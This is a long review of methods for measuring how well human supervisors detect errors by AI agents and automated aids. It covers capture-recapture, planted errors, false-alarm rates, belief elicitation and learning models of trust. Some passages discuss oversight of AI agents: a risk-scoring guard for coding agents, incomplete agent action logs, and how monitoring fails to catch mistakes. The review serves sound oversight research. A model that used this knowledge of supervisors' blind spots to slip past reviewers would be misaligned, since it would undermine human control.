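Errors are rarely equally easy to find, though. If 50 of 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle, two reviewers who each catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones will each find 50 errors. Both will find about 41 of the same errors, nearly all obvious. The formula then gives a total of 61 errors instead of 100, so each reviewer appears to catch 82 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent.

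Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough, and that the underestimates were substantial. El-Emam and Laitenberger, who tested two-inspector models in simulations, judged Chapman's version more favourably, but they mainly asked whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a document again. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the model puts the total at 24, so the estimated detection rate is 83 per cent instead of 67. Both figures are above the required 57 per cent, the average they cite for software inspections, so the decision is still correct, but someone who wants to know the detection rate itself gets a figure that is too high.

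A capture–recapture estimate can also be too high if the reviewers tend to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs, so an estimate from such a pair could be inflated. Arguments for adding a second checker often assume independence too. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, projects that a person who notices 80 per cent of laboratory hazards and an AI system that notices 70 per cent would together miss only 6 per cent. That figure (0.2 × 0.3) is right only if the two sets of misses are unrelated.

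Capture–recapture also requires knowing when two reviewers have found the same error. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to several incomplete logs of an agent's actions. In one set of simulations, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions 95 per cent of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but only 40 per cent when the records were matched by what each action did. Reviewers' comments have no identifiers, and two people may describe the same bug quite differently. In another simulation, the logs lost one kind of action a fifth more often than the rest. The interval then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time and was hardly any wider. The method worked in a live test with real losses, where the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 others.

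### Outcomes after release

Waiting to see what goes wrong requires no second reviewer, but the results arrive late and are hard to interpret. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) followed about 900,000 screening examinations in the Netherlands. After a clear result, 1,446 women received a cancer diagnosis before their next screening was due. Radiologists reviewed the earlier images, at first without seeing the later ones, and judged that 345 of these cancers should have led to a recall. The other 1,101 had been invisible or had shown only minimal signs. Counting all 1,446 as misses would have overstated the number of misses more than fourfold. Another 992 missed cancers were found only at a later screening round, and the rounds were two years apart.

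In software, a later fix may have nothing to do with the change under study. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents wrote and open-source projects accepted. Within 30 days, 22.9 per cent were followed by a fix that touched one of the same files. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human reviewers, found that only 4.5 per cent of the pull requests were followed by a fix for a problem they had introduced. The actual error rate is probably higher than 4.5 per cent, since that figure leaves out defects that went unnoticed or took more than a month to surface.

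Busy developers produce more fixes because they produce more of everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers opened a bug-fix pull request within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which defects in the earlier code would not explain. The difference between the two increases was too small to distinguish from chance.

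### False alarms and known-correct work

A perfect detection rate means little if the supervisor gets it by flagging everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a real automatic guard that scores the risk of a coding agent's actions and holds back the risky ones for a person. On 125 test actions chosen to be difficult, the guard held back every dangerous action only at a setting where it also held back nearly all the safe ones.

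Measuring the false-alarm rate requires items that are known to be correct. Evans and colleagues inserted 50 cancer cases and 50 mammograms from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The radiologists called 20 per cent of the cancer-free mammograms abnormal. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a comparable rate for airport screeners because the TIP system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags they rejected. Many of those bags contained electronics that passengers should have taken out, or too much liquid. Buser and colleagues suggest projecting complete images of harmless bags as well.

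In an audit, the false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate. In the earlier example, 20 of the 60 flags were false and about 913 outputs were correct, so the false-alarm rate was 2.2 per cent. If the auditor overlooked half of the errors in the approved sample, the detection rate drops from 46 to 30 per cent, but the false-alarm rate only rises to 2.3 per cent. When most of the work is correct, undiscovered errors hardly change the number of correct outputs. The false-alarm estimate depends much more on whether the auditor judges each flag correctly.

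### How many errors a test needs

A reviewer who catches every planted error may just have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible by the usual 5 per cent standard is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors could still have a miss rate of about 10 per cent.

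The same rule applies to audits. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 approved outputs, the error rate among approved outputs is probably below 1 per cent, as long as the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor catches only a share H of errors, the limit becomes 3/(nH), where n is the number of outputs audited.

When the count is not zero, a standard tool is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. For the developer who caught two of nine errors, the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is 6 to 55 per cent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues rechecked 60 of the fixes that their AI judge had accepted and confirmed 54, or 90 per cent, with an interval of 80 to 95 per cent. Measuring a detection rate of around one half to within ten percentage points requires about 100 errors.

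Most of the uncertainty in the audit of 1,000 outputs comes from the sample of 200, which contained 10 errors. The interval for that 5 per cent error rate is 2.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the supervisor's detection rate could be from about 32 to 61 per cent.

Comparing individuals takes at least as much data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. By the last half-year, high scores left less room for differences, and the same reliability required 189 projections. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person. A developer who reviews 60 changes a day, 3 per cent of them planted errors, would need about eleven working weeks to see 100 planted errors.

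### When reviewers disagree about what is wrong

All of these methods need someone to decide what counts as an error. Researchers often report agreement between reviewers as a kappa, written κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the study of follow-up fixes, the two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 cases, or 90 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement, so κ was 0.77.

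Agreement was lower in Turan's set of 125 agent actions. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and each sorted the actions into those that were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two reviewers, was 0.52. Because a model played the reviewers, the figure is only a rough guide to how much people would disagree. The actions were also harder to classify than most.

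Still, the choice of standard can greatly change the measured detection rate. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and left 38 that needed a person's attention, while the cautious reviewer called 45 safe and left 80. A supervisor who flagged exactly the pragmatic reviewer's 38 would have a detection rate of 100 per cent by that standard and at most 48 per cent by the cautious one. The reference labels were one person's judgments, and the majority verdict of the three characters matched them 74 per cent of the time.

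Users may also change their minds about what they want while the agent is working. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, several participants added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and the researchers adjusted their scoring to match. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but considered that good enough. Others had to compare the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets, and when they found that daily prices varied, three people each wanted a different calculation. In a later study, the researchers had planned to mark each answer right or wrong, but found that "insufficient information" was also a valid answer for some tasks.

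Writing down the standard before the review would settle some of these cases. For the rest, an investigator can report a detection rate under each reasonable standard. Counting only undisputed errors gives a less ambiguous rate but probably overstates detection, since undisputed errors are often obvious.

### Asking supervisors what they believe

The simplest way to learn someone's perceived error rate is to ask for a count. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, asked participants how many of an AI adviser's five guesses they thought were correct. The question measures a belief about work the person has already seen. The researchers asked it late because it might influence whether participants followed the adviser. They paid nothing extra for accurate estimates because earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether payment helps.

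Asking people whether an AI's next output will be correct measures their expectations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) paid participants ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether an AI tool would draw a diagram correctly. A yes-or-no prediction shows only whether someone thinks success is more likely than failure, so people who expect 60 per cent and 95 per cent success give the same answer. Asking for a probability of success, r, distinguishes between them. An investigator can reward honesty by deducting r² from a bonus if the output is wrong and (1 − r)² if it is right. Someone who believes the chance of success is p then expects to lose p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p.

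Confidence ratings for each item can reveal what a supervisor believes about both the assistant's error rate and their own detection rate. Suppose the developer from the first example had been, on average, 95 per cent confident that each of the 58 approved changes was correct. Those ratings imply about three undetected errors. Adding the two flagged changes gives about five errors in all, for an implied error rate of 8 per cent and an implied detection rate of about 40 per cent. If asked for a count of errors, the same developer might well have answered two. The rating question must ask whether the output is correct, because a question about confidence in one's own verdict gives a different answer for flagged items.

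Researchers can also ask people to bet on whether a tool will succeed. After the predictions, Anthis and colleagues asked participants to bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid does not affect the price, people do best to bid what the chance is worth to them. People who had seen the tool fail on 10, 30 and 50 per cent of tasks bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

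Bids like these are a good measure of willingness to rely on a system but a poor measure of its perceived error rate. People who dislike risk bid less, and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid may also reflect doubt about their own skill. Read purely as estimates of success, the bids would imply rates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, far below the 90, 70 and 50 per cent that participants had seen summarised shortly before.

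Paying reviewers to predict their own detection rate can also distort how they review. A reviewer who has predicted 50 per cent and has already caught half of the planted errors can protect the bonus by letting the rest pass. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) identifies which questions researchers can pay people to answer without distorting the task, and gives payment schemes for them that build on the same bidding method. Researchers can avoid the problem once by keeping the question secret until the end, but in an experiment with several rounds people soon learn to expect it.

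## Experiments on judging the reliability of automated aids

Long before coding agents existed, psychologists were asking people to estimate how often automated aids make mistakes. In most of these experiments, the aid gives a short verdict, such as "present" or "cargo vessel", and the experimenter always knows the right answer, so it is easy to compare participants' estimates with the aid's actual error rate. The results depend heavily on how participants learn about the aid's mistakes. Some have to judge for themselves whether the aid was right, some see the correct answer after every decision, and some get a reliability figure from the experimenter, which may be false.

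### Judging an aid without feedback

Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for three-quarters of a second. About half showed a soldier in camouflage, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes not. An automated aid also gave a verdict on every photograph. The experimenters described it as a routine that looked for contrasts suggesting a human.

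In a 1999 version of the task, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the aid's verdict. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten random slides, with each correct answer earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of those who learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of students explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

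A choice like this does not show what error rate the students had in mind. In a 2002 paper, Dzindolet and three colleagues also had students rate the aid's performance after the 200 slides, and half of the students learned its total number of errors first. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that students who knew the total rated the aid more favourably than those who had only their own impressions. This suggests that those impressions were too harsh.

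The 2002 paper explained its results with what it called a "perfect automation" schema, a prior belief that machines rarely make mistakes. Someone with this belief is surprised by each error, remembers it well and rates the machine much lower as a result, but is more forgiving of a human adviser, from whom they expected mistakes. This would explain why students in the experiments favoured automated aids over human ones in their ratings, yet were more likely to ignore good advice when it came from a machine. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the same schema as a possible reason why people often underestimate imperfect aids.

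The schema cannot be the whole explanation, because students also rated a human aid more favourably once they knew its error total. A simpler cause would affect both kinds of aid. Suppose a student gets 75 per cent of the slides right, the aid gets 90 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 30 per cent of the slides:

0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.30

The aid is right in three out of four of these disagreements, but a student who always trusts her own judgement will count every one as an error by the aid and conclude that it is 70 per cent reliable. The aid's error rate is below her crossover error rate, here 50 per cent, so her false alarms outnumber her misses. Overconfidence in her own judgement is enough to make her underrate the aid by 20 points, even if she has no special beliefs about machines.

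Both explanations may be partly right. In further experiments the Dzindolet group published in 2003, students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more. That fits the schema, since an explained error is less surprising. However, the explanation also raised trust in aids that did not deserve it, so it did not make students better judges of reliability.

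The starting assumption that people expect more of machines than of other people may not hold for modern AI. In a later experiment, participants rated a supposed human expert as more reliable than a supposed AI, and the AI as more reliable than a supposed novice. Their trust fell after errors and later recovered, and they were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans.

Without feedback, people also notice an aid's errors mostly on items they find easy. A student who plainly sees a soldier knows that the answer "absent" is wrong, but the same wrong answer looks correct if the soldier is well hidden. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested how errors on easy items affect people's opinion of an aid. Participants searched for targets with an aid that missed easy targets for some groups and difficult ones for others. Those whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with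 it more on the difficult targets, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy items were about as harmful as misses.

People would be right to conclude that a human colleague who overlooks an obvious target will probably overlook a hidden one too. But the targets that are difficult for a machine may differ from those that are difficult for a person. An aid that detects contrast could miss a soldier standing in plain view against a pale wall and still detect one under a bush. Language models' errors on easy tasks raise the same problem.

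### Feedback after every decision

If the experimenter reveals the right answer each time, participants cannot mistake the aid's correct verdicts for errors. Hutchinson and colleagues did this in a series of experiments published in 2022, with 260 students at the University of Western Australia. The students used a set of rules to classify ships on a map into six types, such as cargo vessels. For each ship, they chose a type and rated their confidence, then saw the automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct type, and they moved a slider to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

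In the first experiment, the aid classified 90 per cent of the first 40 ships correctly for one group and 60 per cent for another. For the remaining 80 ships it was right 75 per cent of the time in both groups, and nobody told participants about the change. Their estimates moved slowly towards the true value and never fully reached it. On average, participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, even though they had seen the outcome of every classification. They also gave too much weight to the latest outcome, so an error just before they gave an estimate lowered it sharply.

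Some of the underestimation may come from the answer scale. Researchers who later modelled the answers from the first experiment found that they scattered randomly by about 14 percentage points around each person's underlying belief. Someone who believes that the aid is 90 per cent reliable can answer at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. If the scatter follows a normal curve cut off at 0 and 100, this person's average answer will be about 84 per cent. For someone who believes the aid is 75 per cent reliable, the same scatter lowers the average by only about one point. The slider also started at 50 each time, which could have lowered answers further if people did not always move it far enough.

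Estimates can therefore rise and fall with an aid's reliability and still be too low. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) calls the first property sensitivity and the second poor calibration. It examines sensitivity and calibration while varying how much people use an aid and how noticeable its errors are. Sensitivity here differs from d′, which measures how well people tell individual errors from correct work. The Australian students' estimates were sensitive but poorly calibrated.

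### The delta rule

The later modelling used the estimates of 240 of the students, after the researchers had excluded 20 who did not seem to take the slider seriously. It compared several accounts of how people learn. One of the most successful is the delta rule, a standard model in psychology, in which people correct their estimate a little after each outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

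The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. Take a person with a learning rate of 0.2 who believes that the aid is 80 per cent reliable. The aid is right, then wrong, then right again:

0.80 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.84

0.84 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.84) = 0.672

0.672 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.672) = 0.738

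The error lowered the estimate by 17 points, and the correct verdict that followed raised it by less than seven. The person would need four correct verdicts in a row after the error to get back to 84 per cent. Over a long run, the average estimate still equals the aid's true reliability, because a reliable aid is right far more often than it is wrong and the many small rises balance the few large falls. The delta rule therefore explains why estimates swing after an error, but it can explain why they are too low on average only if people start with a low estimate and learn slowly.

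The rule amounts to a weighted average of past outcomes. With α at 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent and the one before that 12.8 per cent. A person who kept a tally of 100 outcomes would give each a weight of 1 per cent.

No single learning rate suits an aid that may change. A high rate makes the estimate of the aid's reliability react too much to chance, while a low rate makes it slow to reflect a real change. In the version of the delta rule that fitted best, a person keeps two estimates, one updated slowly and the other quickly. They normally answer with the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, they take this as a sign that the aid has changed and answer with the fast one.

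In the group that started with the 90 per cent aid, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 31 percentage points. Here is what the model predicts for a person with these values, after a good run by the aid has brought the slow estimate to 86 per cent and the fast one to 97:

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (end of the good run) | 86% | 97% | 86% |
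| Wrong | 83% | 63% | 83% |
| Wrong | 81% | 41% | 41% |
| Right | 81% | 62% | 81% |

The first error hardly changes the answer. A second error pushes the estimates more than 31 points apart, and the answer falls by half. One success then brings the answer almost back to where it was. Someone with a lower threshold would have reacted this way to the first error.

The slow estimate causes most of the lag. At a rate of 0.03, it takes about 23 outcomes to close half the gap between the estimate and the aid's true reliability. When an aid's reliability falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the errors are often too scattered to trigger the fast estimate, so a supervisor who learns this way will need dozens of outcomes to adjust.

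The researchers compared models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule scored best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. In the eighth it came second, but only because of one participant with an unusual pattern of answers. The tally model, in which people weigh all their experience equally, did badly throughout. In the one condition where the aid's reliability stayed at 75 per cent, it scored worse than a model in which people learn nothing, even though tallying is the right method for an aid that never changes.

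Participants differed widely in ways the group results do not show. The best-fitting model was clear for 83 per cent of them. Among these, the simple or two-speed delta rule fitted best for between 26 and 61 per cent, depending on the condition. For between 9 and 37 per cent, the best fit was a model in which people keep their estimate until enough evidence builds up against it, and then replace it in one step. For between 7 and 47 per cent, it was a fixed estimate that never responded to the aid's performance. This was especially common when the aid's reliability fell from 90 to 70 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered. These people had seen the right answer every time, and presumably either did not notice the drop or did not think it worth moving the slider for.

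### Stated reliability and first impressions

A person's first estimate of an aid's reliability often comes from a manual, a vendor or a colleague. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers studied what happens when that information is wrong. One experiment lasted two days and another four. All participants used an aid that was 75 per cent reliable while also doing a second task. The experimenters told some participants that the aid was 90 per cent reliable, others 75 per cent and the rest 60 per cent. At the start, participants believed the figure they were given.

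After the first day, the group with the inflated figure gave estimates that did not differ significantly from the true 75 per cent. The group with the low figure still underestimated the aid at the end, even in the four-day experiment. The delta rule does not predict this difference. Estimates that start at 90 and 60 per cent are equally far from the truth, and at a learning rate of 0.03 both would be within about three points of the true figure after 50 outcomes.

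A general tendency to underestimate aids would help explain the result, because it would pull the high group's estimates down towards the truth and help keep the low group's estimates below it. In that case, the high group was accurate because two errors cancelled out, and a vendor could not safely rely on exaggeration to make users' estimates accurate. People may also underestimate an aid that performs badly at first. In an experiment on judging colours, trust declined in a group whose aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability over 300 trials, but rose in a group whose aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent. Trust ratings are only indirect evidence of people's estimates.

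The false introductions made little difference to how much people used the aid. The soldier-detection task gave a similar result when students saw the aid's verdict before they answered. The experimenters truthfully told them that the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. At every level of reliability, students were more likely to err by following a wrong verdict than by overruling a correct one. Dzindolet and colleagues estimated the probability of error at 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. They conclude that people misuse an aid when they see its verdict first, whereas students who had to answer before seeing the verdict later refused to rely on an aid that was more accurate than they were.

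A strong tendency to follow wrong advice need not be the main source of error if wrong advice is rare. Suppose the two probabilities apply to the aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. In 200 slides, the aid gives 20 wrong answers, and the student accepts about five of them. The student also overrules about 23 of the 180 correct answers, so most of the student's mistakes come from relying on the aid too little. With an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, the student would accept about 22 wrong answers and overrule about 16 correct ones.

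How well people use an automated aid depends on which figures they are given about its reliability. Du and colleagues had 60 participants keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect detector. Some participants learned how often the detector was right overall. Others learned how likely a threat was when the alarm sounded and how likely an image was to be safe when it didn't. Another group learned what share of threats set off the alarm and what share of safe images did not. This last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others.

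Du and colleagues explain why with an example from airport security. If an alarm detects 95 per cent of threats, stays silent for 95 per cent of safe bags, and one bag in 100 contains a threat, then only 16 per cent of alarms are real. An officer responding to an alarm needs the 16 per cent figure, but is told "95 per cent", and few people can work out the difference in their heads. A supervisor who knows an agent's benchmark score but has to decide about one suspicious change has the same problem.

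Misjudging an aid's reliability matters most when the aid is barely worth using. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research by Wickens and Dixon, who found that an aid less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. Someone who thinks a 95 per cent reliable aid is 85 per cent reliable loses little if they keep using it, but someone who thinks an 80 per cent reliable aid is 70 per cent reliable may abandon a useful tool.

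### Noticing an unannounced decline

Automated systems can get worse without warning, for example after a software update or a change in the material they work on. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked how large a decline has to be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario had at least 60 training trials, in which the aid was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and then 100 trials in which its reliability was unchanged, 5 percentage points lower or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual classifications and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its overall performance had permanently declined.

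The researchers then estimated the probability that a participant had pressed the button by a given trial. They used logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds as a straight line:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + bL

P is the probability of a report and L is the loss of reliability in percentage points. The number a describes how ready people are to report a failure when nothing has changed, and b describes how quickly reports increase with the size of the loss. When P is 50 per cent, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The loss at which half of the participants report a failure is therefore

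L = −a/b

After 100 trials, a was −0.788 and b was 0.312 for the aid that started at 75 per cent, which gives a threshold of 2.5 points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 4.1). For the aid that started at 90 per cent, a was −2.359 and b was 0.514, which gives a threshold of 4.6 points (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 5.6).

It seems to follow that people are worse at noticing a decline in an aid that started out better. Tan and colleagues are more careful. They point out that the shape of the curve also differs between the two conditions, and they suggest that a good record makes people more conservative about reporting. The equation supports this reading. It gives the following probabilities that a typical participant has reported a failure after 100 trials:

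| Actual decline | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

A typical participant would have nearly a one-in-three chance of reporting a failure in the aid that started at 75 per cent even if it had not declined. Reporting failures this readily reflects a lower threshold and does not make participants better at telling a real decline from bad luck. If reports of failure count as detections when an aid declined by 5 points and as false alarms when it did not decline, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.0 for this aid and 1.5 for the one that started at 90 per cent. The criterion (c) is about 0 and 0.6 respectively. Participants were apparently better at recognising a decline in the more reliable aid, but they required more evidence before reporting it.

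A decline is easier to recognise in a more reliable aid because its number of errors varies less by chance. An aid that is 90 per cent reliable makes an average of 10 errors in 100 trials, and if the errors are independent, that number typically varies by about 3. An aid that is 75 per cent reliable makes an average of 25 errors, which typically varies by about 4.3, so five extra errors could more easily be due to chance.

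The estimated thresholds also depended on the number of trials. They were 16 to 18 points after 20 trials and still about 10 points for both aids after 40. The 20-trial estimates are extrapolations, because no aid in the experiment declined by more than 10 points. The difference between the two aids became statistically clear only after 80 trials.

The thresholds are probably higher in ordinary work. The participants knew that the aid might decline, had a button for reporting it, and had just seen the normal error rate in a training phase. The aid also did decline in two-thirds of the scenarios, which would encourage reporting. A developer whose coding agent gets slightly worse after an update has none of these advantages, and may not see 100 checkable results of the same kind in a week.

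### Complacency

A different line of research found that people watch automation too little, even though the experiments on estimates found that they think it worse than it is. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sometimes it failed to correct one, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

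For some participants, the automation had a constant reliability, either high (it caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions) or low (56 per cent). For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability detected only about a third of its failures, while those using automation of changing reliability detected about four-fifths. In a second experiment, when participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected failures very well whether or not the reliability changed.

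Parasuraman and his colleagues called the poor monitoring complacency, a word already used in aviation for pilots with "a low index of suspicion". The contrast between the two experiments suggests that participants lacked attention rather than suspicion. Watching the gauges was easy enough on its own, but when participants also had to steer and manage fuel, they seem to have taken attention away from the task that the automation was already doing. The term complacency suggests that operators overestimate the automation, but participants whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions seem unlikely to have called it excellent if they had been shown its record and asked.

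An operator can underestimate an automated aid's reliability and still check the gauges too seldom, because a low estimate does not necessarily justify frequent checks. An operator who believes that the automation handles 80 per cent of malfunctions, when the true figure is 87.5, still expects most glances at the gauges to reveal nothing. Each glance also takes time away from steering, where neglect shows immediately.

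The two kinds of experiment also differ in how participants learn of errors. Hutchinson and colleagues showed participants every mistake the aid made, and participants gave those mistakes too much weight. In the flight simulator, participants had to find the failures themselves. If a system is 87.5 per cent reliable and an operator notices only a third of its failures, the operator will see it leave about 4 malfunctions in 100 uncorrected, rather than 12 or 13, and may reasonably conclude that it is 96 per cent reliable. Poor monitoring can thus lead operators to overestimate reliability, which then seems to justify even less monitoring. Whether a supervisor overestimates or underestimates an automated system depends partly on whether someone else points out its errors.

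People's use of automation can also stop matching their opinion of it once they settle into a routine. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of three subsystems manually or automatically, and switch at any time. One subsystem failed periodically. Participants differed greatly in which form of control they preferred, but they rarely switched during a session, even straight after a failure.

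Some researchers doubt that missed failures are evidence of complacency. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that the operator looks at the automation less often than they should, given how often it fails and what else needs watching. The 1993 experiments did not measure where people looked. They show that people notice far more failures when the automation's reliability changes or when they have no other tasks, but it is harder to say how much monitoring would have been right with all three tasks running.

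Correcting operators' beliefs may not be enough to improve their monitoring. In a 2004 study summarised by Du and colleagues, Bagheri and Jamieson used a similar set of tasks and told participants that the automation's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", whichever was true. These participants showed no clear improvement in trust or performance compared with participants in an earlier study who had not been told the reliability.

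## Experiments and surveys on judging language models' accuracy

The aids in those experiments gave a short verdict on one kind of item. A language model usually adds an explanation in fluent prose, and it can answer questions on subjects as different as physics, tax law and infant sleep. People estimating how often it errs can therefore also judge by the wording of its answers and its record on other kinds of question, both of which can mislead them.

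### What readers make of an explanation

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the chosen letter is a measure of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this model confidence with human confidence, the probability a reader gives that the model's answer is right. Readers saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's probability.

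GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. A version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words, and the researchers measured its confidence by asking it in a second prompt whether its answer was true. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each judged 40 answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations.

The researchers used two measures. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the share of right answers, calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and weighting each group by its size. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident in each of 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 60 per cent confident in each of another 20, of which 10 are right. The differences are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.20. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen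 right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. This reader's AUC is 0.55. A reader who rated all 40 answers at 55 per cent would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5, and would not know which answers to check.

The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For readers it was 0.59 or 0.60 with all three models, which is only slightly better than guessing. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal spread, AUC converts to the sensitivity measure used for reviewers:

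d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

That gives the readers a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 and the models about 1. Readers were also much worse calibrated than the models. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' calibration error was about 0.29, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly did not do clearly better.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers at each level of model confidence, which overrepresented questions the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. A reader used to easier questions might reasonably expect 80 per cent and look badly overconfident here. Such an expectation would not explain the low AUC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers, not on how high their ratings were overall.

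In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the model's certainty in its answer. Readers had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with statements of certainty alone. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence.

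Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the existing ratings in which the wording was uncertain when the model's confidence was low and confident when it was high. In this selection, participants' calibration and discrimination both came closer to the models', but their own answers did not improve. After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants gave their own, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give a person a better one, but it would be more useful to a supervisor who can send doubtful work back.

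It is unclear why models explain uncertain answers so confidently. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

### Easy problems and hard problems

People also judge a model by which questions it gets wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, a habit they call human projection. In their model, an AI has a single level of ability, each task has a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. People do not know how hard a task is for the AI, so their estimate is a mixture:

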